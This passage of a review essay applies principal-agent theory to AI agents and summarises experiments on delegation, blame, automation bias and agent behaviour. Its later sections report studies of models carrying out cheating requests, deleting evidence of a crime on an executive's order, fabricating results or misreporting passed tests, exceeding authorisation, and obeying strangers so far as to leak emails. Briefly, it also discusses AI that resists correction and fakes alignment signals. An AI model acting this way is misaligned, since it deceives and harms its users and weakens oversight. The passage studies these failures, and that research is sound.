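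This asymmetry does no harm if all the agents have the same goals, but Rauba and colleagues argue that they may not, citing experiments in which language models pursued goals nobody had given them. They recommend the traditional remedies of closer monitoring against hidden action and better screening against hidden information. Their paper proposes research and doesn't test whether these remedies work on software.

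Shared goals may not be enough if some of the work mainly helps another agent. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) sets up a game in which one agent does the work of looking something up and the next agent gets most of the benefit. Agents may also disagree about facts. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), the agent has a mistaken picture of how its actions affect the world. The principal estimates this picture and works out the smallest payments that will lead the agent to do what she wants. For instance, a robot that wrongly believes a road is icy would need a larger reward for taking it. The method assumes the principal knows the truth, so it doesn't suit a principal who delegates because the agent knows more.

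### Delegating some decisions but not all

A principal may not know how far an AI agent's aims differ from hers. In the pollution example, the legislature loses 0.04 under full delegation if the agency is 0.2 too strict. If the agency is equally likely to want the right policy or to be 0.4 too strict, its average bias is the same, but the average loss doubles to 0.08.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when a principal should delegate despite such uncertainty. They prove that she should let an agent make every possible decision for her only under very strict conditions. If she learned exactly what the agent believes and wants, she would have to agree with how it ranks the options in every case.

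Delegating a limited set of decisions requires much less. Suppose a forecaster is so overcautious that it always rains when he puts the chance at 60 percent and never rains when he puts it at 40. The principal has no idea whether it will rain, and someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if it does. She should let the forecaster decide whether to buy it, whatever the price. At 90 cents he will refuse the ticket even when it is sure to pay, but she would have refused it too.

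An agent may also be worth having because it can do things that the principal can't. In another of their examples, Alice faces one of three boxes at random. The boxes have average payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67 if opened, so she would leave the last one shut, and her expected payoff is 0.67. Bob has the same beliefs and preferences but can also reach two other boxes, worth 2.5 and 5. If he faces one of the five at random, his expected payoff is 1.9. Alice would gain by delegating to him even if he kept a fee of 1, which would put their interests at odds. But a more capable agent can also make delegation worse, because it may have access to more harmful options.

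Herrmann and colleagues assume that both sides always choose the option with the highest expected value for them. They admit that AI systems rarely behave this consistently, and suggest that less predictable systems would be even harder to trust with everything.

### Human and AI agents compared

These models keep some of the old assumptions about agents and drop others.

| | Human agent | AI agent |
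|---|---|---|
| Motive | Has interests of his own before taking the job | Gets its aims from training, which may miss what the designers wanted |
| Pay | Works for money | Earns nothing, though its provider does |
| Sanction | Can lose his job, money or good name | People can restrict, retrain or stop it |
| Copying | No two people are the same | Thousands of copies can share one fault |
| Inspection | Costly to watch and may resent it | Easy to record but hard to interpret |
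| Speed | Works at about the pace of his supervisor | Can produce more than people can check |
| Rent | Goes to the agent | Goes mostly to the company behind the agent |

A designer chooses an AI agent's goal, so in principle the agent's goal matches the designer's. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a conflict arises as soon as the stated objective differs from what the designer really wants. The system then does well by its own objective at the designer's expense, as a self-interested employee would. They also consider more advanced systems that might resist correction. Such a system's willingness to ask for human input could be a sign that its aims are close to its designer's, since a system with different aims has more to lose from asking. But a system with different aims could fake this sign by asking only about decisions where it has little at stake.

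Carlier and Davidson think the absence of wages would make little difference to agency models, because computing power or another resource could replace money. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) applies a stricter condition, counting a contract as an incentive only if the agent's behavior can respond to it. That response should be measured for each system, because a promise of more computing power may have no effect on a program that wasn't trained to seek it.

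**Sanction.** The law controls human agents partly by making them liable for misconduct. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes this as a basic difference between human agents and software, which has no money or reputation to lose. People can still shut the software down, but the principal may not be able to. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes the customer's right to withdraw an AI agent's authority from the owner's power to switch it off. A customer who withdraws that authority may still depend on the vendor to stop the program.

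Both powers depend on people staying in control. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong objected to Hanson's argument on these grounds, since contracts in agency models are usually assumed to be enforceable. Carlier and Davidson reply that people would soon stop using AI agents they couldn't hold to an agreement. That seems too optimistic if the benefits are large and the losses are slow to appear.

A principal who tests one copy of a program learns about all of them, so adverse selection is easier to deal with than it is among job applicants. Copying could also reduce rents, because identical agents can compete for the same task. But a hundred copies may make the same mistake at once, so having one check another may help little. Copies might also find it easy to coordinate, which Hanson lists among the things that make agency problems worse.

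When a company inspects an AI agent's work, it can record everything the agent does and run the same case again, which it can't do with an employee. But the records can mislead if they include a reviewer's corrections. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is right two thirds of the time and a reviewer who catches 70 percent of its errors. The finished work is right 90 percent of the time, so the agent looks 35 percent better than it is. If a manager then removes the reviewer, accuracy falls back to two thirds. Azevedo therefore recommends judging the agent by its work before correction.

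The faster an agent makes decisions, the smaller the share a supervisor can check. A supervisor who can check 50 decisions a day can review half the work of an employee who makes 100, but only 0.5 percent of the work of software that makes 10,000. Limited review matters most when the agent is often wrong. In another of Azevedo's examples, an agent is right 55 percent of the time, its reviewer catches 65 percent of the errors in the output she reads, and the company needs 80 percent accuracy. She would have to read at least 85 percent of the output, so delegating would save the company little of her time.

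In the example with the two Llama models, the rent, a profit of 14, goes to the company that provides the service. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, describes a market in which firms compete to design, deploy and make money from AI agents. The size of the rent will depend partly on how strong that competition is. Hanson compares AI systems to slaves, who lost most of their earnings above subsistence to their owners. For rents to accumulate as Christiano fears, AI systems would have to keep some of what they earn, as money, computing hardware or influence over people. A program has little chance to do this if its owner switches it off after each task.

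## Experiments on people who delegate to AI

People who delegate to another person often feel less responsible for the result and receive less blame for it. Researchers have recently tested whether delegating to software has the same effects.

### A donation with real money

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked people to choose between donating $5 for a mosquito net that would protect one child and donating $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The net was the default. Hüholt and Szech paid out the donation for one participant in ten, and nobody's own pay depended on the choice. Participants could also delegate the choice, some only to an AI and others only to another participant. Those who delegated would never learn which charity got the money.

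The first experiment had 800 participants, mostly students. The second had about 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, and for some of them the donation was only hypothetical.

| | Delegated to an AI | Delegated to a person |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, real donation | 17.0% | 6.8% |
| Second experiment, real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Second experiment, hypothetical donation | 25.9% | 20.7% |

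More people delegated to the AI than to a person in every version of the experiment, although most still made the decision themselves. Hüholt and Szech argue that people bear more responsibility when a decision is real, and so have more to escape by delegating. This fits the rise in delegation to the AI but doesn't explain the fall in delegation to people, which the researchers had not expected.

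They also asked participants in the second experiment how responsible they felt, how responsible they wanted to be and how strong a moral obligation they felt. On a 5-point scale, people who delegated gave ratings 0.76 points lower on average than people who decided for themselves. The drop was 0.24 points larger when the delegate was an AI than when it was a person. For felt responsibility alone, the extra drop was 0.19 points. Hüholt's doctoral dissertation at Karlsruhe, *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (2026), reports the same two experiments, so it isn't independent confirmation.

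These ratings don't prove that delegating made anyone feel less responsible. Hüholt and Szech randomly assigned the type of delegate, but participants chose whether to delegate, and those who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate.

The students' reasons suggest that the AI was also popular because many expected it to make a better decision. Of the 68 who delegated to the AI, 30 gave this reason and 13 wanted to hand over responsibility. Of the 27 who delegated to a person, only one expected a better decision and 12 wanted to hand over responsibility. Similar numbers in each group wanted to hand over responsibility, so most of the difference in group size came from students who expected the AI to decide better.

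Hüholt and Szech suspect that this belief is partly an excuse. Among people who could delegate to an AI, the average rating of AI's ability to make such decisions was 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases. This supports their suspicion, but the effect is small. Participants also didn't know that the AI was a neural network trained to imitate the choices of participants who had decided for themselves.

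### Selfishness through ChatGPT

*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025) used a dictator game in which people divided $10 between themselves and a recipient. They could involve ChatGPT, which then carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35 percent did so, although they had no money to gain by delegating and it made the experiment take much longer. Those who did gave the recipient significantly less than people who didn't involve ChatGPT.

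To check that this came from how people saw the AI, Tontrup and Sprigman ran a version in which an ordinary computer program followed the same steps. People with more generous attitudes were significantly more likely to use ChatGPT, as were those who thought it bore more responsibility for the transfer. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that greedy people were more likely to use it. It also suggests that a machine can make selfishness more comfortable for people who would otherwise feel bad about it, much as human agents did in Hamman and colleagues' experiments.

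### Who gets the blame

Other people may not accept that the machine was responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 1,801 people were told about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against some applicants. One member was always human, and the other was either another human or an AI system. The story didn't indicate which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant more responsibility for the human.

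Observers gave the human about 65 points when the teammate was an AI and 51 to 55 when it was a colleague. They thought the AI had less freedom to decide for itself. In the experiment that measured this belief, it statistically accounted for a little under half of the difference.

People who imagined themselves on the team showed the same effect as observers. They accepted 7 to 10 points more responsibility when working with an AI than with a colleague. This seems to contradict Hüholt and Szech, but the situations differ. The donors had handed over the whole decision, never saw a bad result and rated their own responsibility separately. In the bank scenario, participants imagined that they had worked on the decision, knew it had caused harm and had to divide the responsibility between themselves and the AI. An AI may therefore reduce people's sense of responsibility when they hand over a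 decision but not when they share it, though neither set of experiments tested both arrangements.

A principal can feel less responsible even as observers blame her more, because she knows she didn't make the choice, while they look for someone who could have prevented the harm. A machine that seems to have little freedom isn't a convincing candidate. People also judge themselves more leniently than observers do. In Nyilasy and colleagues' last experiment, observers gave the human beside an AI 64 points, while people imagining themselves in that role gave themselves 56. The gap was about as large beside a human colleague (55 against 45), so AI isn't its cause. A principal who feels less responsible may therefore be surprised by how much others blame her.

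A person who delegates to an AI may lose money. In the trust game in *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026), lenders were more willing to delegate a lending decision to an algorithm than to a person. But borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated, especially to an algorithm. They explained that the lender seemed to have made little effort. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes five games in which people similarly cooperated less if they knew that ChatGPT had decided for the other player.

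Some experiments find that using a machine does not bring more blame. Hüholt and Szech cite a 2021 study by Feier and colleagues, in which people punished decision-makers who had delegated to a machine less for a bad outcome than those who had delegated to a person. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people punished selfish choices equally whether the advice had come from an AI or a human, though they held human advisers more responsible. Ismagilova and Ploner (2025), in *Ain't blaming you*, found that people judged financial decisions largely by their results, whether the agent or an algorithm had decided.

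### Instructions, developers and blame

Some of this disagreement may come from how much the principal leaves to the machine. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied this in five experiments with almost 700 people. In each story, somebody lost money because a person or an AI hacked into bank accounts. Participants rated the human and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so blaming one more did not require blaming the other less.

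| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to make money by hacking, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| Human tells AI to make money, and it chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI sets its own goal and chooses to hack | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells human to make money, and he chooses to hack | 94 | 26 |

A principal who specifies the crime keeps most of the blame, while one who specifies only the goal passes much of it to the AI. This is compatible with Nyilasy and colleagues' results, because in their stories nobody knew what the AI had decided by itself. People also blame a human more than an AI for the same choice (94 against 74, last row).

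When Carro and Lagnado added to the story a developer who had skipped security tests, participants judged the user less harshly but hardly changed their view of the AI. Describing the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, had a similar effect. The average blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, though her actions were the same. Blame in these experiments depends partly on how many other parties the story mentions, which matters in real disputes where a customer, a vendor and a model developer can each blame the others. But participants were reacting to short stories, and assigning blame had no consequences for them.

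### What happened to algorithm aversion

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it afterwards, even when it did better than the human alternative, a pattern that became known as algorithm aversion. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people sometimes give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of experiments since 2020, concludes that neither pattern describes people in general. People may reject a useful system because they don't understand it, or rely on a bad one because it lets them avoid responsibility.

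The aversion had seemed strongest for moral decisions. Much of that evidence came from asking people to judge machines making such decisions in hypothetical cases, whereas Hüholt and Szech gave people a decision of their own to make. Someone can disapprove of machines making moral choices and still let one make an awkward choice for them. Hüholt and Szech's results don't refute Dietvorst's original finding either, because the donors never saw the AI make a mistake.

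Part of what looked like distrust of machines may have been a wish to keep control, which Bartling, Fehr and Herz had found in people delegating to other people. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) separated the two motives by measuring each participant's willingness to delegate to an AI and to a person, in laboratory experiments on hiring and forecasting with real money at stake. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. If the experiments had offered only the AI, this general reluctance could have looked like algorithm aversion.

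### What people want to hand over

Willingness to delegate also depends on the task. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of a task an AI should do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). Each person rated nine of 45 possible uses, one from each of nine areas of life. Travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support averaged 1.51. Overall, people wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15 percent of cases and none of it in 16 percent.

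Trust in the AI was strongly associated with willingness to delegate. With other factors held constant, one more point of trust on a 5-point scale went with 0.47 points more willingness to delegate. People who had used AI for the same task or expected to save money also wanted to delegate more, and those who thought life would become less fulfilling wanted to delegate less. Privacy concerns were not significantly associated with willingness to delegate once the other factors were held constant.

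The survey respondents trusted human workers more than AI agents (3.41 against 3.02), although people in the experiments delegated more readily to AI. The respondents were probably imagining a human worker who knew the job, such as a travel agent, while the human delegate in the donation experiment was another participant. The survey also measured what people said they would want rather than what they did, and 62 percent of the sample already had a positive view of AI.

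In written answers about how the AI should do the task, 48 percent asked it to do the work itself and 66 percent asked for help or collaboration, with some asking for both. Wheeler and colleagues emphasise those who wanted the AI to do much of the work but leave them the final decision. Only about 9 percent explicitly asked to review, approve or otherwise control the work. Others may have assumed that the AI would ask.

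### Regret after the AI agent acts

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied what happens when an AI agent acts without asking the user. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files, run commands and send messages from the user's computer. They rated the agent on a 5-point scale after each of five tasks.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
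|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

In a study by Pochampally and colleagues, all 20 students complained that an AI agent had sent an email without asking them to confirm. The agent had followed its instructions, which were to write the email and send it, and one student admitted having told it to do so. The students still expected to review the email before the agent did something they couldn't undo. The researchers call this delegation regret. In Steffel and Williams's experiments, people delegated partly to avoid regretting a choice, whereas these students regretted how much they had delegated.

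High stakes alone didn't produce this reaction. Submitting the wrong assignment could have hurt a student's grade, but the AI agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it. The email, by contrast, went to someone else and could not be recalled. Even a harmless action could be unwelcome if it was unexpected, and eight students were surprised that the AI agent had saved a schedule to their folder.

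The sample was small, and the students worked with invented documents and a test email account. They also rated the email as the least successful task, so some of their discomfort may have been about its quality. Even so, their strong wish for confirmation suggests that an instruction to act doesn't always mean the principal has given up her veto.

### People who keep a veto

A confirmation step helps only if the person reviewing the decisions overturns the right ones. Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. A reviewer corrects 40 of its 100 mistakes but also overturns 5 percent of its correct decisions, which adds 45 new mistakes. The final number of correct decisions is 895, five fewer than without her review.

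Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite signs that it is wrong. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, looked for it in three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants in all three followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, however, they were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched group stereotypes, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. The civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made them more careful.

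In their comparison, people did not give algorithms special deference, but people can still defer too much to both algorithms and experts. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counted how often people switched from their own answer to an AI's wrong one. The American public did so in 9 percent of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 3.9 percent. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. These figures leave out people who never noticed a problem because the AI had not warned them of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, but its size varies with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for their decisions.

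Professionals can sometimes recognise a bad recommendation. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research at a child welfare hotline, where staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when its risk score was wrong. However, *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a 2019 laboratory study by Green and Chen in which an algorithm's advice made people's predictions more accurate, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm's own. The people in that study would have done better by always following the advice.

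Real judges often overrule algorithms. *Man and machine* cites Stevenson and Doleac (2024), who found that a convict's age, employment and race helped predict when judges would depart from the algorithm's advice, and that Black people received longer sentences. This looks like selective adherence outside the laboratory, though judges may also have known things about a case that the researchers didn't. The review also cites a study in which one group of judges did better than the algorithm, so removing every judge's veto would make some decisions worse.

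Reviewers could better judge when to overrule an AI if they read an explanation of its decision. In two further experiments, with 393 and 492 people, Hüholt showed participants an AI's decision and offered them an explanation. Most chose to see it, but those who wanted to defend their views were less likely to, especially when the AI's decision went against their judgement. Such reviewers would tend to skip the explanation when they were most likely to veto the decision.

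## Experiments on how AI agents carry out delegated tasks

A reviewer with a veto can stop an AI agent's mistakes, but an agent can also do harm by doing exactly what its user asked. For example, a taxpayer might have software prepare her tax return. If the software skipped half her receipts and reported that it had checked them all, it would be an unfaithful agent. If it hid some of her income because she told it to, it would be a faithful agent following a bad instruction. It might also serve its developer instead of her by steering her towards a paid service that the developer sells.

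### Requests that leave the cheating unsaid

Much of the evidence on bad instructions comes from *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). They ran 13 experiments with over 8,000 participants, according to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research.

In the first experiment, 597 people watched the same ten die rolls on a screen and were paid according to the reported results, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. An honest report paid 35 cents in total, while reporting ten sixes paid 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves. The others had to delegate the reporting to a computer program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

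| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Entered each roll | about 95% |
| Program following rules | Wrote down which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Program trained on examples | Chose honest, partly dishonest or always-six examples | about 50% |
| Program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

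Someone who writes a rule to report every 1 as a 6 has to state the lie, while someone using the dial can ask for profit and leave the program to work out the rest. Köbis and colleagues argue that this vagueness makes cheating easier on the conscience. But honesty also fell among the people who wrote rules, which the researchers had not expected and vagueness can't explain. People may also have felt less responsible, as some donors who delegated to an AI did, but the participants' answers about their emotions showed no clear pattern.

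The figure for the dial may overstate deliberate cheating, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. People who set it at random would have looked honest about 14 percent of the time. But they would have chosen maximum profit in only about one dishonest case in six, whereas the institute's summary puts the share at between a third and a half. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported rolls directly instead of sorting people into categories. Deliberate cheating therefore accounts for much of the effect, though perhaps not all.

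In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the levels of honesty among those who did were almost the same as in the first. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more people would delegate when the method was vaguer, but about half delegated whichever method they had, so the people who took advantage of a vague instruction did not seem to have sought one out.

### Machines that do as they are told

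People now instruct AI agents in ordinary language, much as they would an employee. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for the die-roll task, one set for a human agent and one for a machine. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. The writers didn't ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from people.

The human and machine agents, however, behaved very differently. A separate group of 975 people acted as agents and could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the principal had intended, so refusing to cheat could cost them money. They still carried out only 42 percent of the requests for full cheating, one of which ended "please cheat for the maximum". GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, carried out 93 percent. The gap remained when people and the machine got the instructions meant for each other, so differences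 in wording don't explain it.

In a further test, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98 percent of requests for full cheating, and Meta's Llama 3.3 with 79 percent. Köbis and colleagues then tried three warnings: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting. They put each one in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's message. Only the ban at the end of the user's message made honesty the most common response in all four models. This remedy is awkward because someone must write a separate ban for every task, and a user who wants to cheat won't add one.

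The researchers also used a tax game closer to ordinary life. People earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income for a 35 percent tax, which went to the Red Cross. This time the 695 principals asked for slightly more cheating from machines than from human agents. On average they intended a machine to declare 82.9 percent of their income and a human agent 85.0 percent. The table shows what agents did when the principal wanted to declare nothing.

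| Agent | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Machine | 35% | 4% | 61% |

In the tax game, machines were again much more likely than people to cheat in full, but they were completely honest just as often. Human agents often cheated partially, which machines almost never did. The idea that people refuse and machines obey therefore fits the die-roll task better than the tax game.

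In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people chose agents based on their past die-roll reports instead of writing instructions. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine. This is an example of the ally principle, at the expense of whoever pays for the cheating. Yet 74 percent of the people who wrote instructions, in both the die-roll task and the tax game, said they would rather do such a task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

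### Newer models and worse requests

These four models are now old. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) tested 16 models in January 2026, several of them newer, on a much more serious request. Each model monitored staff messages at a fictional company, with orders to protect profits and obey the chief executive. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud, gone to meet the chief executive, and then written from the basement, bleeding and asking for help. The chief executive told the model to delete everything the employee had sent that day.

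The models obeyed in 105 of 160 runs, and in 85 of those they wrote reasoning that acknowledged the fraud or the violence. GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Mistral Large did this every time, and Gemini 3 Pro did it nine times out of ten. o3, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never obeyed. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten of its runs.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was tested in both studies, carried out nearly every request to cheat at dice but refused all ten requests to hide a crime. How serious the wrongdoing looks therefore seems to matter a great deal, and a game played for cents may exaggerate how readily a model would help with fraud. However, Rivasseau used a single melodramatic scenario, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

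### Work that only looks finished

AI agents also mislead the people they work for. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that contained obstacles such as broken tools. The agents typically guessed the results, substituted other sources or made up files instead of reporting the problem. Changing the instructions to discourage this helped only a little. Such deception is a form of hidden action, because the user receives a finished report and can't tell whether the agent did the work.

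*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave later models programming tasks that they could not complete honestly, because one of the tests contradicted the rest of the task. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the faulty test in 238 of them. The other three models in the main comparison cheated in 264 of 360 attempts. When agents cheated, they clearly explained the conflict to the user only 27 percent of the time. Some could truthfully report that all tests had passed, so checking the report against the test results would not have exposed them.

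The models' answers to written dilemmas poorly predicted their actual behavior, although a comparison of only five models is imprecise. A principal who wants to screen AI agents should therefore observe how they carry out tasks rather than ask them what they would do.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested whether agents cheat more when they have a deviant peer. It placed agents in teams with another AI agent that stayed silent, posted an honest message, or posted a deviant one.

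| Model | Cheated with silent peer | With honest peer | With deviant peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% |

The choice of model affected the results far more than the peer did, except with DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the team's messages, so its results don't show whether a peer could influence it. Because the differences between models are so large, choosing an agent without testing it is risky, but a fairly short test could reveal a lot.

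An agent can also exceed its authority just to get a job done. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), ordinary pressures led agents to overstep more often than malicious instructions did. Agents overstepped in 13.9 percent of cases when they consulted the user and in 21.7 percent when they didn't. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because the agents chose when to ask. But it fits the wish of the students who wanted their AI agent to check with them before emailing a professor. Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the user before finishing in 45.6 percent of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.3 percent.

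### What sways a shopping agent

A shopper who tells an AI agent to buy the better of two products gives it a lot of discretion. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models make such choices in over 80,000 trials, varying features of the product pages. They also had 30 people choose between the same pairs. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen, for people and for five of the models. The promotional labels included "best seller" and claims that experts recommended the product.

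| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Promotional label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 62 | 25 | 13 |
| o3 | 13 | 78 | 15 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 | 47 | 33 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2 | 49 | 34 | 31 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 89 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents' choices are strongly biased. This seems fair for GPT-4.1 Nano, which usually bought whichever product it saw first. But a shopper who hasn't stated a preference may well want the cheaper or better-rated product, so a strong response to price or ratings isn't necessarily a failure. Only eight of the 17 models responded more strongly to the labels than people did. For o3, the effect of a label rose from 8 points to 48 when the two products had the same price and rating, and using a label to break a tie does little harm.

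The result for Claude Sonnet 4 is more worrying because labels had a large effect on its choices even when the products differed in price and rating. A seller can add a label at almost no cost and so influence the buyer's agent, which then partly serves the seller even though nobody has instructed it to.

The agents treated stated preferences as nearly absolute. When Cherep and colleagues told them that the user distrusted experts, the labels lost nearly all their effect. When the user was described as being on a tight budget, price overrode almost everything else. Yet someone on a tight budget might gladly pay a dollar more for a much better product. As in the ice cream cone problem, the agent has been told one of the user's wishes but not how much it matters to her.

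### Dearer flights for richer users

An agent with access to a user's email can infer much more about the user. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, ran 325,000 trials in which invented users made identical requests for flights, health insurance or doctoral programmes. Eight of the 13 models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. The price gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance, compared with $92 and $122 for GPT-5.5.

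This could be good service, since a rich traveller may want business class, and Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show whether it is. It is harder to defend when the user has asked for the cheapest flight. In that case, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $128 for poorer users and $336 for richer ones. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models rarely disclosed that they had considered anything besides price.

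Priyanshu and colleagues call this "adversarial delegation" because the personal information that makes the agent useful also lets it act against the user. Nobody in the experiment rewarded the agent for recommending expensive tickets, so it was not serving a seller. An agent that disregards a request for the cheapest flight is unfaithful even if it has no motive.

Hiding the user's finances from the agent removed most of the gap. Hiding her job or neighbourhood generally did not, and sometimes widened the gap, because other details still revealed her wealth. A price limit in dollars also brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models.

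### Bargaining through a weaker model

But a price limit can backfire when the agent has to bargain. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate with each other over electronics, vehicles and property. Each buyer's agent had a budget, and each seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. Buyers' agents bargained less hard when the budget was generous, and the average discount varied by almost 9 percentage points across budgets. Some revealed the budget when the seller's agent asked, despite instructions not to unless necessary, and then paid more than the list price. A user may therefore do better to tell the agent the price she hopes to pay rather than the most she can afford.

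Zhu and colleagues also measured the cost of using the weaker model. Compared with negotiations in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1, buyers with a weaker model paid 1 to 2 percent more, while sellers with a weaker model took in 7 to 14 percent less. The sellers' profits would fall by a larger percentage than their revenue. For example, if goods that cost $80 sell for $86 instead of $100, revenue falls by 14 percent but profit falls by 70 percent. Weak models also broke strict limits more often. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in about 12 percent of cases, compared with about 2 percent for GPT-4.1.

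*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) finds that more capable models achieved more of the possible gains when bargaining over supply contracts and were better at avoiding contracts that would leave their own side worse off. The AI agents reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time and achieved 95.4 percent of the possible gains. But they took about three rounds, whereas perfectly rational bargainers would have needed 1.25 on average. After subtracting the cost of delay, the agents kept only 66.2 percent of the possible gains, compared with 96.4 percent for the rational bargainers.

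People may not realise that the AI agent representing them is a poor negotiator. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes a December 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude models trade belongings on behalf of 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. Anthropic's own report, *Project Deal*, counts 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. In a parallel experiment that the company kept secret from participants, Claude Opus 4.5 represented some people and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 represented others. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* reports that people with Opus closed about two more deals on average and that Opus got $3.64 more for identical items. The people with the weaker model generally didn't notice their disadvantage, so they had no reason to ask for a better model.

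### Orders from strangers

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested whether AI agents would obey people who weren't their owners. The agents carried out most of these people's requests, and in one case disclosed 124 email records. They refused only overtly suspicious requests, such as one to hand over their own configuration files. Employers would not accept this readiness to obey other people from an employee.

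In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) are concerned about "shadow principals", such as developers, platforms and advertisers, whose aims may affect an agent's recommendations while the user believes it works only for her. Their argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how often this happens.

### Which failures agency theory explains

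| What the agent did | Kind of failure | Who loses |
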